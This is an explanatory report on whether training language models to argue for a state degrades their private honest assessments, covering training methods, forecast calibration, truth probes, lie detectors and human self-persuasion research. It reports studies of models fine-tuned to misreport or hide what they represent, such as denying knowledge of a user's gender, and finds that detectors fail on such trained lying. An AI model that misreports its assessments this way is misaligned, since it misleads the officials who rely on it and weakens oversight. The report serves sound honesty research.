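# Whether training AI models for persuasive national advocacy degrades their honest assessments

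## The question and the training it concerns

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the largest ones, which most people use as chatbots. Advocacy training changes a model so that it argues persuasively for an assigned side, which in this report is a state. A government that has trained a model to argue its case in public may also want to ask it privately how good that case is. Whether the training degrades those private assessments is an open empirical question. It is part of a wider problem in AI safety, which is that training a model to do one thing can change what it does elsewhere.

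### A fisheries ministry with two jobs for one model

Suppose a fisheries ministry has closed part of its waters to foreign trawlers. A neighbouring state claims that the closure breaks a treaty that gave its boats access, and takes the dispute to binding arbitration. The ministry uses a language model to write press releases, newspaper columns and replies to hostile journalists, all arguing that the fish stock was collapsing and that the treaty allows emergency closures. A month later, the ministry's legal adviser asks the same model how likely their own country is to lose the case.

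The adviser has asked a neutral question, one that calls for the model's best judgment and assigns it no side. Suppose the neighbour offers to settle for 40 million euros, while a defeat would cost 100 million. If the real chance of losing is 60 percent, fighting on costs 60 million on average, and the ministry should settle. If the model puts the chance at 30 percent, fighting appears to cost only 30 million, and the ministry turns the offer down. It then loses 20 million euros more on average than if it had settled, because the model that made the forecast had also been trained to write the ministry's advocacy.

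The adviser would have trouble catching this. A state that loses after being told it had a 30 percent chance of losing may simply have been unlucky, so one arbitration isn't enough to measure the damage. That takes many questions with known answers. Models also forecast badly for reasons unrelated to advocacy, and the ministry wants to know only how much worse the training made the model.

### What governments do already

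Japan has the arrangement that comes closest. Its Digital Agency runs Gennai, a platform that has given about 180,000 officials access to generative AI since May 2026. The agency's slides for a panel on the future of the civil service, *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), describe an app for drafting the government's answers in parliament. The app analyses a lawmaker's question, searches for supporting material, drafts an answer that follows a given line, predicts follow-up questions and checks for contradictions. It is meant to save time. Ministries take an average of seven hours and 16 minutes to draft an answer, according to a government survey that The Straits Times cited in *Japan govt launches large-scale Gen AI pilot programme for civil servants* (2026). A trial has since begun, and Jiji Press reported in *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* that the app offers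 a "policy explanation" mode and a "political judgment" mode. In May, before the trial, the digital minister told the upper house that his staff had drafted that day's answer with Gennai and that they, and then he, had checked it, as United Daily News reported in *日本政府AI「源內」上路 數位大臣曝國會答詢也靠AI*.

Officials can use the same platform for analysis. In August it offered four general chat models, three from Anthropic's Claude family and one from Amazon. The Digital Agency also plans a marketplace where officials share ready-made AI routines, and its draft categories include both press releases and social media posts, and legal analysis and comparisons of policy options. The platform therefore covers both of the fisheries ministry's jobs, though not necessarily with the same model. The agency describes searching, drafting and checking, but no attempt to train a model to persuade. A cabinet plan of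 July 2026 has the agency compare models for bias toward particular values, among other things. The fisheries ministry would need a check of that kind before and after advocacy training.

A second case, from the United States, is a procurement plan rather than a deployed system. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) hopes to buy, within five to seven years, groups of language-model agents that would increase the scale of its influence operations abroad, according to a document that The Intercept described in *Pentagon Document* (2025). The software would read online discussion, reply with messages that serve the command's aims and "suppress dissenting arguments". SOCOM also wants simulated populations on which planners could test a campaign first, so the same purchase would cover both persuasion and assessment. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told The Intercept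 that planners trying to understand a foreign country may rely on an AI that is likely to tell them what they already want to hear. His concern is relevant here, but he was describing a general tendency of language models, so it is not evidence about the effects of training them for advocacy. SOCOM's spokesman replied that Pentagon rules require human oversight and that the operations do not target Americans.

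Governments can also try to influence models that other people own. The Washington Examiner found in *Israel funds front websites* that Israel pays a consultancy, Clock Tower X, for websites meant to influence what chatbots tell their users, although the newspaper could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of them. Some departments avoid the problem by not having a model write their advocacy. The Irish Times reported in *Government departments are using AI* (2026) that Ireland's finance minister said his department's interim strategy allows AI only as an aid, not as the author of speeches or parliamentary answers.

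### Three ways to make a model an advocate

A large model contains many billions of numbers called weights. The program converts incoming text into numbers, multiplies and adds them together with the weights through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Everything the model retains from training is stored in the weights, including grammar, treaty law, the biology of cod and the tone of a press release, and developers do not reserve separate regions for facts and style.

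The weights begin as random numbers. During training, the program predicts the next word of a real passage, compares its prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this across trillions of words. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples or rewards that somebody has chosen.

The ministry's cheapest option is to use a **system prompt**, a block of standing instructions that the operator places before a conversation, instead of training the model. The prompt might tell the model that it is the ministry's spokesman and should defend the closure. This works because the model's existing weights already make spokesman-like sentences probable after text of that kind. A system prompt doesn't change those weights, so it is not advocacy training, which makes it a useful comparison. If the adviser's answers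 are slanted only when the spokesman's instructions are present, starting a new conversation without those instructions fixes the problem.

Operators can rewrite such instructions in minutes, and outsiders cannot easily tell when they have. On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. When the Associated Press asked it about the 2020 election, it contradicted the president, answering that official sources show no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that it began refusing political questions before the launch event ended. New instructions or a filter could cause that change, while retraining two companies' models in an afternoon is hard to imagine. No outsider has confirmed the cause, however. *US government's new AI chatbot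 pulls back from debunking Trump*, an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, said it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings, and the chatbot was still contradicting the president about inflation the next day.

**Supervised fine-tuning** changes a model's weights by training it on examples. The ministry might collect 5,000 questions from journalists, each with the reply an experienced press officer would give. Training makes the press officer's words more probable by reducing the sum of −log *p* over all the words in the replies, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word. A word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a word with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore acts mostly on the places where the model would have written something else. Some of these differences are stylistic. Others change the claim, as when the press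 officer wrote that the stock "was collapsing" and the model would have written that the surveys disagree. Much of the worry about advocacy training arises because the formula treats both kinds of difference alike.

**Reinforcement learning** gives the model no texts to copy. The model writes several replies to a question, each reply gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable. People are too slow to score hundreds of thousands of replies, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. For the ministry, raters would read two replies to the same question and mark the more persuasive one. The reward model learns to give each reply a number *r* such that

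P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Two replies with equal scores should each win half of their comparisons, and a reply that scores one point higher should win about 73 percent. The developers then adjust the advocate to raise its average score, commonly with a deduction that grows as its word probabilities move away from those of the original model. If the deduction is small, the advocate's probabilities can end up far from the original's.

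These methods could easily have different effects on the adviser's answer. The system prompt leaves the weights alone. Supervised fine-tuning ties the model to texts that someone at the ministry wrote and can read through beforehand, so if the press officers kept to the truth, the examples are true. Reinforcement learning has no such anchor, because it rewards whatever persuades the raters. If they prefer a confident invented figure to a hedged real one, invented figures become more probable, although nobody at the ministry asked for them. If the raters check facts and mark down errors, the same method could make the advocate more careful. (Experiments have measured what training for persuasion does to accuracy.)

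Reinforcement learning may not be the most harmful of the three methods. A model trained to imitate 5,000 columns that call the closure lawful may learn the claim along with the style. Reinforcement learning works on sentences the model already had some tendency to write, so it might disturb less of what the model has learned. Developers also mix the methods, for instance by keeping the spokesman's system prompt in place throughout fine-tuning.

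### Advocacy and lying

An advocate need not lie. The ministry's columns could contain three kinds of material, and they threaten the adviser's answer in different ways.

Some of it will be carefully selected facts. "The stock fell by 40 percent in six years" may be accurate even though the column leaves out last year's recovery. A model trained on such sentences would learn nothing false from them, but it might be less likely to mention the recovery when the adviser asks about the case.

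Some of the material will be contestable judgment, stated forcefully. Competent lawyers may differ on the claim "The treaty plainly allows emergency closures", but the word "plainly" presents it as settled. Such claims bear most directly on what the adviser wants to know, because the chance of losing depends largely on whether the judges accept that reading. A fact-checker would find no error in the sentence, so a model whose estimate on that one point had moved from 40 to 70 percent could pass every test of factual knowledge and still mislead the ministry about the arbitration.

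The rest, if the ministry permits it, will be false, such as the claim that "no foreign boat holds a licence" when the ministry itself issued twelve. Falsehoods are the easiest material to find and remove before training. They are also what most people have in mind when they worry about a propagandist model, but experiments on models trained on false texts may be little guide to a model that a ministry trains only on selective and contestable ones. Government advocacy published under a ministry's own name probably consists mostly of selected facts and forcefully argued judgments. This is less certain for covert operations of the sort SOCOM wants to automate.

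### Two opposed expectations

On one view, here called the role view, advocacy is a role that a model can adopt and drop. The model learned to write from a wide range of speakers, including prosecutors, defence lawyers, press officers and auditors, and it could not have predicted their words well without picking up on who was speaking. Advocacy training then improves only one of these many roles. When an adviser asks for an assessment, the question looks nothing like a journalist's and comes without instructions to act as a spokesman, so the model answers as an analyst would. Supporters of this view can add that good advocacy requires an accurate picture of the case's weak points, because a columnist who cannot see the strongest objection cannot answer it. However, a model can have an accurate picture of the weak points and still fail to report them when asked a neutral question.

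On the spillover view, training on advocacy changes the model's behaviour in every context, because the same weights produce both the columns and the forecasts. After training, two versions of the ministry's model could write identical columns but answer the neutral question differently, one giving a 60 percent chance of losing and the other 30. If the training set contains only replies to journalists, both versions fit it equally well and earn the same rewards, so nothing in the ministry's data favours the honest one. Which version the ministry gets depends on which was easier to reach from the starting weights, and "the state is right" might be easier to learn than "argue that the state is right when addressing the public".

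A defender of the role view would answer that the starting weights already separate spokesmen from analysts, so the model can more easily learn to argue for the state only when acting as its spokesman. This seems to be the main point of disagreement, and argument alone will not resolve it. Spillover could also vary in scope. The training might shift the model's view of only this arbitration, or of every dispute in which the state has a stake, or it might leave a general habit of overclaiming that appears even in a forecast of next year's herring catch. A ministry that tested only for the general habit could miss a slant confined to the arbitration.

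The direct test is to ask the model the same neutral questions before and after advocacy training, without the spokesman's system prompt either time, and compare its answers with what turns out to be true. No published experiment appears to have done this with a model trained to argue for a state. The evidence comes from related cases, such as people who argue positions assigned to them, models trained to persuade on other subjects, and models that already lean toward one country although nobody set out to make them advocates.

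## What it means for a model's honest assessment to degrade

Suppose the fisheries ministry puts the same neutral questions to its model before and after advocacy training, and the answers differ. Such a change could be any of at least four faults, each needing a different repair, though people tend to call them all "drift".

In the mildest form of degradation, the model's advocacy style carries over into its assessments, but its estimates don't change. The adviser asks for a balanced memo and gets one that reads like a newspaper column, with the ministry's best points first and its worst ones in a subordinate clause. But if she asks only for the probability of losing, the model still answers 60 percent. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found a related problem when they fine-tuned models on documents that treat a chosen claim as true. The models tended to bring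 up the claim in answer to unrelated questions unless the researchers tagged those documents and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Misreporting is worse, with the model answering 30 percent even though its internal representation of the case still contains whatever led the original model to answer 60. If the representation itself has changed, 30 percent is now the model's best estimate. The last possibility is general inaccuracy, such as overconfidence about every dispute, whether or not the ministry's state is involved. The model's errors would then understate the strength of the state's case about as often as they overstated it.

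One round of training could cause several of these faults at once. Forecasts are a good place to start telling them apart, because once a dispute ends, the ministry can check the forecast against the result.

### Calibration, accuracy and slant

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims prove true, so about 70 percent of the claims it rates 70 percent likely are true. A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If the home state wins 40 of 100 disputes and the model gives it a 40 percent chance in every one, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish strong cases from hopeless ones.

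The Brier score penalises both kinds of failure. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of disputes, *f* is the forecast, and *o* is 1 if the state wins and 0 if it loses. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always gives 0.50 scores 0.25. For the model that always forecasts 0.40, each of the 40 wins adds 0.36 and each of the 60 losses adds 0.16, which averages to 0.24. Suppose that after advocacy training the model forecasts 0.60 for the same disputes. Each win then adds 0.16 and each loss adds 0.36, so the score worsens to 0.28.

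To test whether the shift is specific to the home state, the ministry needs a second set of questions. Suppose it uses 100 disputes between other states, in which the first-named state also wins 40, and forecasts for that state move from 0.40 to 0.45. Training has then raised forecasts by 0.05 where the home state had no stake and by 0.20 where it did, so the drift specific to the home state is 0.15. The ministry should name its own state first throughout the home set, so that any habit of favouring the first-named party, which may explain the entire 0.05, affects both sets and cancels out in the subtraction. The two sets should also be similar in subject and difficulty. If one is about fishing rights and the other about borders, the 0.15 could reflect the subject instead of the state.

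The whole 0.20 matters to the adviser, because she bases her decision on the forecast as it stands. The 0.15 helps the ministry work out where the error came from.

Forecasts can also become less accurate while their average stays the same. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 0.60 to 50 disputes, of which the state wins 30, and 0.20 to another 50, of which it wins 10. The model is calibrated and distinguishes stronger cases from weaker ones, and it scores 0.20. After training, it assigns 0.75 and 0.05 instead. The average forecast is still 0.40, so there is no slant, but the model has become overconfident and its score worsens to 0.2225. Training can also shift forecasts in the state's favour and make them more accurate, as it would if the original model assigned 0.30 to disputes of which the state wins 40 percent and training raised that to 0.40. The ministry therefore has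 to measure slant and accuracy separately.

Slant is also easier to detect than a loss of accuracy. In the main example, the Brier score worsened by 0.04, but with 100 independent disputes the standard error on that change is about 0.02, so luck in the outcomes could account for a good part of it. The rise in the average forecast from 0.40 to 0.60 does not depend on who wins the disputes. A ministry would probably notice that its model had become more favourable long before it could prove that the model had become less accurate.

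All of this assumes the ministry can get a number from the model. It can ask for a percentage or calculate one from the model's word probabilities. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a common version of the second method, P(True). The prompt shows the model a statement and asks whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and the score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. If the model gives 0.45 to A and 0.30 to B, the score is 0.60. Advocacy training could change the written percentage and the P(True) score by different amounts, so the ministry has to use the same method before and after training.

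### Why accuracy is not honesty

A Brier score cannot distinguish a model that misreports from one that is mistaken. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate the two by comparing what the model states, what it believes and what is true. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie if it is meant to mislead, and a false belief counts as an inaccuracy. Each of their 1,500 test cases has a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to answer falsely. They also ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms and add two indirect yes-or-no questions. If the answers are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief. Across 27 models, the newest from early 2025, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87)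 but less honest (−0.60).

This procedure treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, which is a problem for the ministry because the adviser's question is neutral. If advocacy training had taught the model to misreport in answer to neutral questions too, Ren and colleagues' procedure would record the misreport as a belief and find no lie. Detecting it would require some evidence of the model's beliefs other than its answer to the adviser. Ren and colleagues also leave out omissions and questions on which people reasonably disagree, which together make up most of the content of a ministry's columns.

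### Truth probes

One place to look for that evidence is inside the model. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every fragment of text. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones using only these activations.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, give a clear recipe. They feed the model 800 true and 800 false statements and record the activations at the last fragment of each, at one chosen layer. They then fit a logistic regression, which finds a weight for every activation such that

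P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a statement scores higher the further its activations lie along it. The authors then rescale the score so that known falsehoods average 0 and known truths average 1. If "the treaty allows emergency closures" scored 0.3 before advocacy training and 0.7 afterwards, that would be some evidence of a changed representation.

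The ministry would need to train a new probe after the advocacy training, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction in which the model encodes truth. When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned one model on bad medical advice, the cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. An old probe could therefore suggest that the model's beliefs had changed when only its encoding of truth had.

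*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models trained to predict words develop such a direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that can tell which sort of text it is reading will predict the next words better. The paper reproduces the effect in a single-layer toy model, which first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. If this explanation is right, training a model on ministry columns that set a doubtful legal claim among accurate catch figures might move its representation of the claim toward the true side, though nobody has tested this.

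Probes detect more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well word patterns alone predict the truth labels in the datasets Marks and Tegmark used for their 2023 probes, and on most of them the result was close to chance. Probes trained on sentences about which number is larger or smaller judged Spanish translations with 97 percent accuracy, against 49 percent for word patterns. But when the training sentences all said "larger than" and the test sentences said "smaller than", the probe on a model with 13 billion weights was right only 7 percent of the time, so it had nearly everything backwards. On a model with 70 billion weights, it was right 55 percent of the time.

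von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other things that probes might be tracking by mistake. In one test, the model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the two candidate answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The true answer breaks the instruction and the false one obeys it. A probe built from plain true and false statements ranked the true answer above the false one in only about one pair in ten. The other tests pitted truth against how likely the answer was, and against what a character in the prompt privately believed. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three. The authors then built a probe that passed them all, partly by training it on questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer. They had designed its training data with those tests in mind, however, and they expect that further confounders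 remain.

The main risk for the ministry is that probes may track plausibility rather than truth. A model trained on 5,000 columns containing "the treaty plainly allows emergency closures" will assign that sentence a high probability, whatever it represents about the law. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might respond to likelihood or coherence, and that plausible-sounding falsehoods are unlike the simple facts on which the probes were trained. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier criticism that a probe may pick up what people commonly believe, or what somebody in the text believes. In the paper's own experiments, on fairly small models, even irrelevant preceding sentences could shift the readings. One possible control is to probe the neighbour's arguments as well, since the ministry's columns will quote them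 to rebut them. If the readings for those arguments also rise, the probe is probably responding to familiarity.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also give direct evidence that detectors struggle when lying comes from training. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. Some, for example, assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. A standard probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 when models were instructed to lie. On the models trained to lie, it scored 0.52, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. A probe that uses the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" scored 0.65. The best result, 0.82, came from a second language model that read the first one's written reasoning, but this test included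 only cases in which that reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that no current detector supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Three criteria of belief depth

Another approach, which the French translations suggest, is to infer a model's beliefs from what it does when nobody asks about them. Slocum and colleagues propose three criteria for how deeply a model holds a claim: whether it uses the claim in related reasoning, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents known truths. One of their examples is the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

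To test **use in related reasoning**, they set tasks that depend on the claim but don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The fisheries ministry could ask how much the treasury should set aside for damages. Losing would cost 100 million euros, so if a model puts the chance of losing at 30 percent but recommends a reserve of 60 million based on expected cost, it is still calculating with the old figure of 60 percent.

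To test **resistance to challenge**, the researchers tell the model that its training included something false and ask it to reason from first principles. They also ask it to find the errors in a text that asserts the claim, and have a second model dispute the claim with it over four turns. A model that gives way does not necessarily disbelieve the claim, because Sturgeon and colleagues found that some models also abandon true statements when told that many experts disagree. The ministry should therefore also challenge a few answers it knows to be right and compare the results.

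Measuring **internal resemblance to known truths** takes two kinds of probe. An ordinary truth probe, a classifier trained on general knowledge, tests whether the model's internal representation of a claim resembles those of known truths. A stricter, adversarial probe is trained on many implanted falsehoods as well as truths, to find any direction in the model's activations that separates them. Finding one doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the training documents may have left some other trace.

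A model can meet some of the criteria and fail others. When models had only read a false claim in their system prompt, an ordinary truth probe suggested that they believed it, and they used it in their work, but they often dropped it when challenged. Another model, fine-tuned on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, applied that law to physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. The ministry would want all three kinds of evidence before concluding that training had changed what its model represents as true.

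### A test that separates the four faults

The ministry can combine these measurements to compare the original model with the trained one, again without the spokesman's system prompt. Each fault should produce a different pattern of results.

| Test | Leaked manner | Misreporting | Changed representation | General inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare forecasts on home-state disputes | No change | Move toward the state | Move toward the state | Worse, but with no slant |
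| Bare forecasts on other states' disputes | No change | Little change | Little change | Worse by a similar amount |
| Related tasks, such as the reserve for damages | No change | Fit the old forecast | Fit the new forecast | Worse for every state |
| Challenge to the new answer | Nothing to withdraw | Returns toward the old forecast | Keeps the new forecast | No particular pattern |
| Truth probe on the ministry's claims | No change | No change | Closer to known truths | No shift specific to those claims |

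To test whether the persuasive style has carried over into the trained model's assessments, the ministry also needs readers to compare the two models' memos without knowing which model wrote which. If the trained model's memos read as advocacy but the forecasts it gives on their own have not changed, only the style has carried over.

The measurements in the first two rows are easy to run and fairly reliable, and they detect general inaccuracy. We need the other three to tell misreporting from a changed representation, but they are much weaker. The probe also only scores statements, so it can test the claims behind a forecast but not the forecast itself.

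A model that shows the misreporting pattern is not necessarily concealing anything. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex, without any sense of saying something false. "Thirty percent" could be such a reflex, and it would still mislead the adviser.

### When a contradiction is not a lie

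The table rests on the assumption that the model has one belief for its answer to match or contradict. Suppose the model tells a journalist that the closure is plainly lawful and tells the adviser, in a separate conversation, that the state will probably lose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the model may hold different beliefs in the two conversations, in which case it need not be lying to either person. The paper's main example is Google's Gemini with a system prompt telling it that it is Qwen, a different model. Gemini then kept calling itself Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to talk it out of this. The effect disappeared when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". If Gemini had merely been obeying its instructions, both prompts should have worked equally well, so the researchers think the first one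 changed what Gemini took itself to be.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in activations in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to a model and tracked how it represented answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" By the end, answers it had represented as false were represented as true, and vice versa, while representations of basic science facts stayed roughly the same. They had trained their probe to withstand "opposite day", a game in which the model gives the opposite of each real answer, so a simple reversal of behaviour does not explain the result. They suggest that the model may be playing a role that fits the conversation. The dispute remains open, because a role that changes the activations this much is hard to distinguish from a temporary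 belief.

People face the same problem with each other, but they have more evidence. Someone who knows what a person wants and sees what they do can often infer what they believe. Smith and colleagues point out that it is unclear what, if anything, a language model wants, and that in plain conversation it does nothing but produce words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly notes that decision theory derives an agent's beliefs from its preferences, and that it has no equally firm starting point with a language model. Several accounts of a model's beliefs may therefore fit everything it writes.

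Researchers deal with this by choosing a definition of lying, and the choice can determine whether a reply counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief in that same context. By that standard, the fact that the model told the adviser something else is not enough to make its reply to the journalist a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues compare every statement with what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, so by their definition the reply is a lie even if the model holds different beliefs in the spokesman role. Their definition doesn't help in judging the answer to the adviser, because the default assistant gives that answer and would be compared with itself. The ministry could use the original model's answers as the standard instead, but then a model that had learned something true from the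 columns would count as lying.

"Honest" therefore cannot mean quite the same thing for a model as for a human official, whose colleagues expect one view of a case no matter who asks. The ministry can check accuracy and calibration without settling what the model believes. An honest assessment also agrees with what the model internally represents as true, but this has to mean what it represents in the adviser's conversation, not the spokesman's, and the evidence for that agreement will be uncertain. A contradiction between the two conversations does not by itself show that the adviser's answer is bad.

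It still matters in practice whether the model is misreporting its estimate or its representation has changed. If the original estimate remains in the model, a different prompt or a little more training may recover it. If it doesn't, questioning the model won't recover it, and the adviser should ask a model that has not had the advocacy training.

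## Why people come to believe what they argue

The fisheries ministry could run its test on a press officer as well as on a model, asking her how strong the case is before and after she spends a month defending it. Psychologists have run shorter versions of this experiment since the 1950s.

Research on self-persuasion has produced two findings that people often treat as one. In counterattitudinal advocacy, a person argues for a position she does not hold, and her attitude shifts toward it. In the saying-is-believing effect, a speaker adapts a message to an audience and later remembers the facts as the message presented them, even if she had no opinion to begin with. *Pro-Attitudinal Advocacy, Depolarization, and Communicative Intentions* (Abeywickrama, 2020), a doctoral thesis, reviews the two separately. They rest on different evidence, and only the saying-is-believing effect depends on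 who is listening.

### Arguing against one's own view

In early experiments published in 1954 and 1956, Janis and King had some people improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with, while others only listened to the speech or read out a prepared text, concentrating on their delivery. According to Festinger and Carlsmith's summary in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), the improvisers' private opinions moved furthest toward the speech. Janis and King thought that improvisers convince themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments for it. If so, the press officer who drafts the fisheries column is more likely to come to believe it than the minister who reads it aloud.

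Festinger and Carlsmith tested a different explanation on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent an hour on two dull tasks, filling and emptying a tray of spools and then turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant was away and offered to hire them to tell the next student, who was really working for the researchers, that the tasks had been fun. He paid some of them one dollar and others twenty, while a control group told nobody anything. Afterwards an interviewer, who did not know which group a student belonged to, asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The interview appeared to be part of a separate survey by the psychology department, so the question was close to neutral.

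The control group rated the tasks −0.45 on average. Students paid one dollar rated them +1.35, while students paid twenty rated them −0.05, which was not significantly different from the control group, so the smaller payment had the larger effect. Raters who did not know the payments also scored recordings of the conversations and found the twenty-dollar students slightly more persuasive, if anything, so the one-dollar students had not convinced themselves by trying harder.

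Each of these averages comes from only 20 students, after the researchers dropped 11 of the original 71. Seven of the 11 were in the one-dollar group, including two who had admitted to the next student that the experiment was boring. People who admit this are probably the least likely to change their minds, so leaving them out may have raised the group's average.

### Adapting a message to an audience

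The other finding takes its name from *Saying Is Believing*, by Higgins and Rholes (1978). Students read about a man whose behaviour could be seen kindly or unkindly, for example as confident or conceited. They then described him to someone they had been told either liked or disliked him, and they slanted their descriptions to match that person's opinion. Their later memories of the original text were slanted the same way, and so were their own opinions of the man.

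Suppose the ministry's surveys show that the fish stock fell, with a wide margin of error. The press officer tells fishermen who already fear the worst that the stock is "collapsing". A month later, the legal adviser asks her what the surveys found, and she remembers "collapsing". She made this error without ever arguing against her own view, and it may be harder to catch than a change of opinion because the adviser takes it for a report of the facts.

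The effect depends on the audience and on the speaker's reasons. In experiments that Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll published in 2005, German students adapted their messages to both Turkish and German audiences, but their memories shifted to match the message only when the audience was German. Echterhoff and others reported in 2008 that memory shifted less when speakers adapted the message for money, to be entertaining, or because the experimenter plainly demanded it. On this evidence, the press officer is less likely to come to believe her message when she writes to a hostile foreign newspaper than when she talks to people whose judgment she trusts.

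### Four explanations

Greenwald (1969), in *The open-mindedness of the counterattitudinal role player*, wrote that how people come to believe what they argue was poorly understood, and listed five promising hypotheses. Four explanations matter most here, one of which applies only to saying-is-believing. They predict different outcomes for someone who argues because it is her job.

Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance starts from discomfort. The press officer knows that she thinks the case is weak, and she knows that she has called it strong. These two pieces of knowledge conflict. Her reasons for saying it, such as her salary or an instruction from the minister, fit with what she said and make the conflict easier to bear. Festinger and Carlsmith treat the total dissonance as a function of

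*D* / (*D* + *C*),

where *D* is the sum of everything that conflicts with the statement and *C* is the sum of everything that fits with it. The theory supplies no units, but if *D* were 4 and *C* were 1, the ratio would be 0.8, and a large bonus that raised *C* to 12 would bring it down to 0.25. She cannot take back a published column. She can come to think better of the case, and the theory expects her to do so most when her reasons were only just enough to make her write it.

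Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s, doesn't rely on discomfort. It holds that people often infer what they think as an outsider would, from what they did and the circumstances. If a student is paid one dollar to praise a dull task, an outsider who hears him will assume he enjoyed it, but if he is paid twenty, the outsider will assume he wanted the money. The student draws the same conclusion about himself. Bem's theory and Festinger's therefore make the same prediction about payment, which is one reason psychologists argued about them for so long.

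The one-sided search for arguments that Janis and King had in mind works through memory. The press officer has to defend the closure, so she looks only for points in its favour. She finds more than she expected, and some are new to her. When the adviser later asks for her honest opinion, those points come to mind first and she gives them more weight than they deserve. This account doesn't depend on why she started looking.

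The last explanation, shared reality, is the one Echterhoff and Higgins give for saying-is-believing. People often decide how to interpret ambiguous facts by reaching a common view with someone else. The press officer treats her adapted message as knowledge if she adapted it to reach such a view with people she trusts, but she has no reason to rely on it if she only wanted to please them or get paid.

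| Explanation | Her superior orders the advocacy | She gets a large payment | Everyone knows she is playing a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Little change | Little change | Little change, because the role explains her words |
| Self-perception | Little change | Little change | Little change, for the same reason |
| One-sided search | Full change | Full change, or more if the money makes her work harder | Full change |
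| Shared reality | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless she trusts the audience's view |

A government spokesperson normally argues under orders, for a salary and in an openly acknowledged role. Three of these explanations imply that she is fairly unlikely to come to believe what she argues, but the one-sided search explanation implies that she is still at risk.

### The replication in 39 laboratories

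After 1959, researchers mostly varied participants' freedom to refuse rather than their payment. Students wrote an essay against their own view. Some were told to write it, while others were reminded that they didn't have to. Those who had a choice usually changed their attitudes more. The average effect in these experiments was 0.81 standard deviations in one meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and 0.51 in another. A typical effect in social psychology is 0.43 or less.

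Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on a much larger scale, recruiting 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They fixed their main analyses before collecting data. They modelled the study on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten people in each group and found an implausibly large effect of 2.40 standard deviations.

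In nearly all the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments on both sides. The committee supposedly had enough arguments against the rise already, so the students were to write only arguments in favour, "whatever one's personal opinion". They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, which would supposedly go to the committee. The experimenter simply told the low-choice group to begin. He reminded students in the high-choice group that the task was voluntary, waited for them to agree aloud and had them sign a form. A third group, also with a free choice, wrote about other topics that future committees should look into. Everyone then rated their agreement that the university should raise its fees, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

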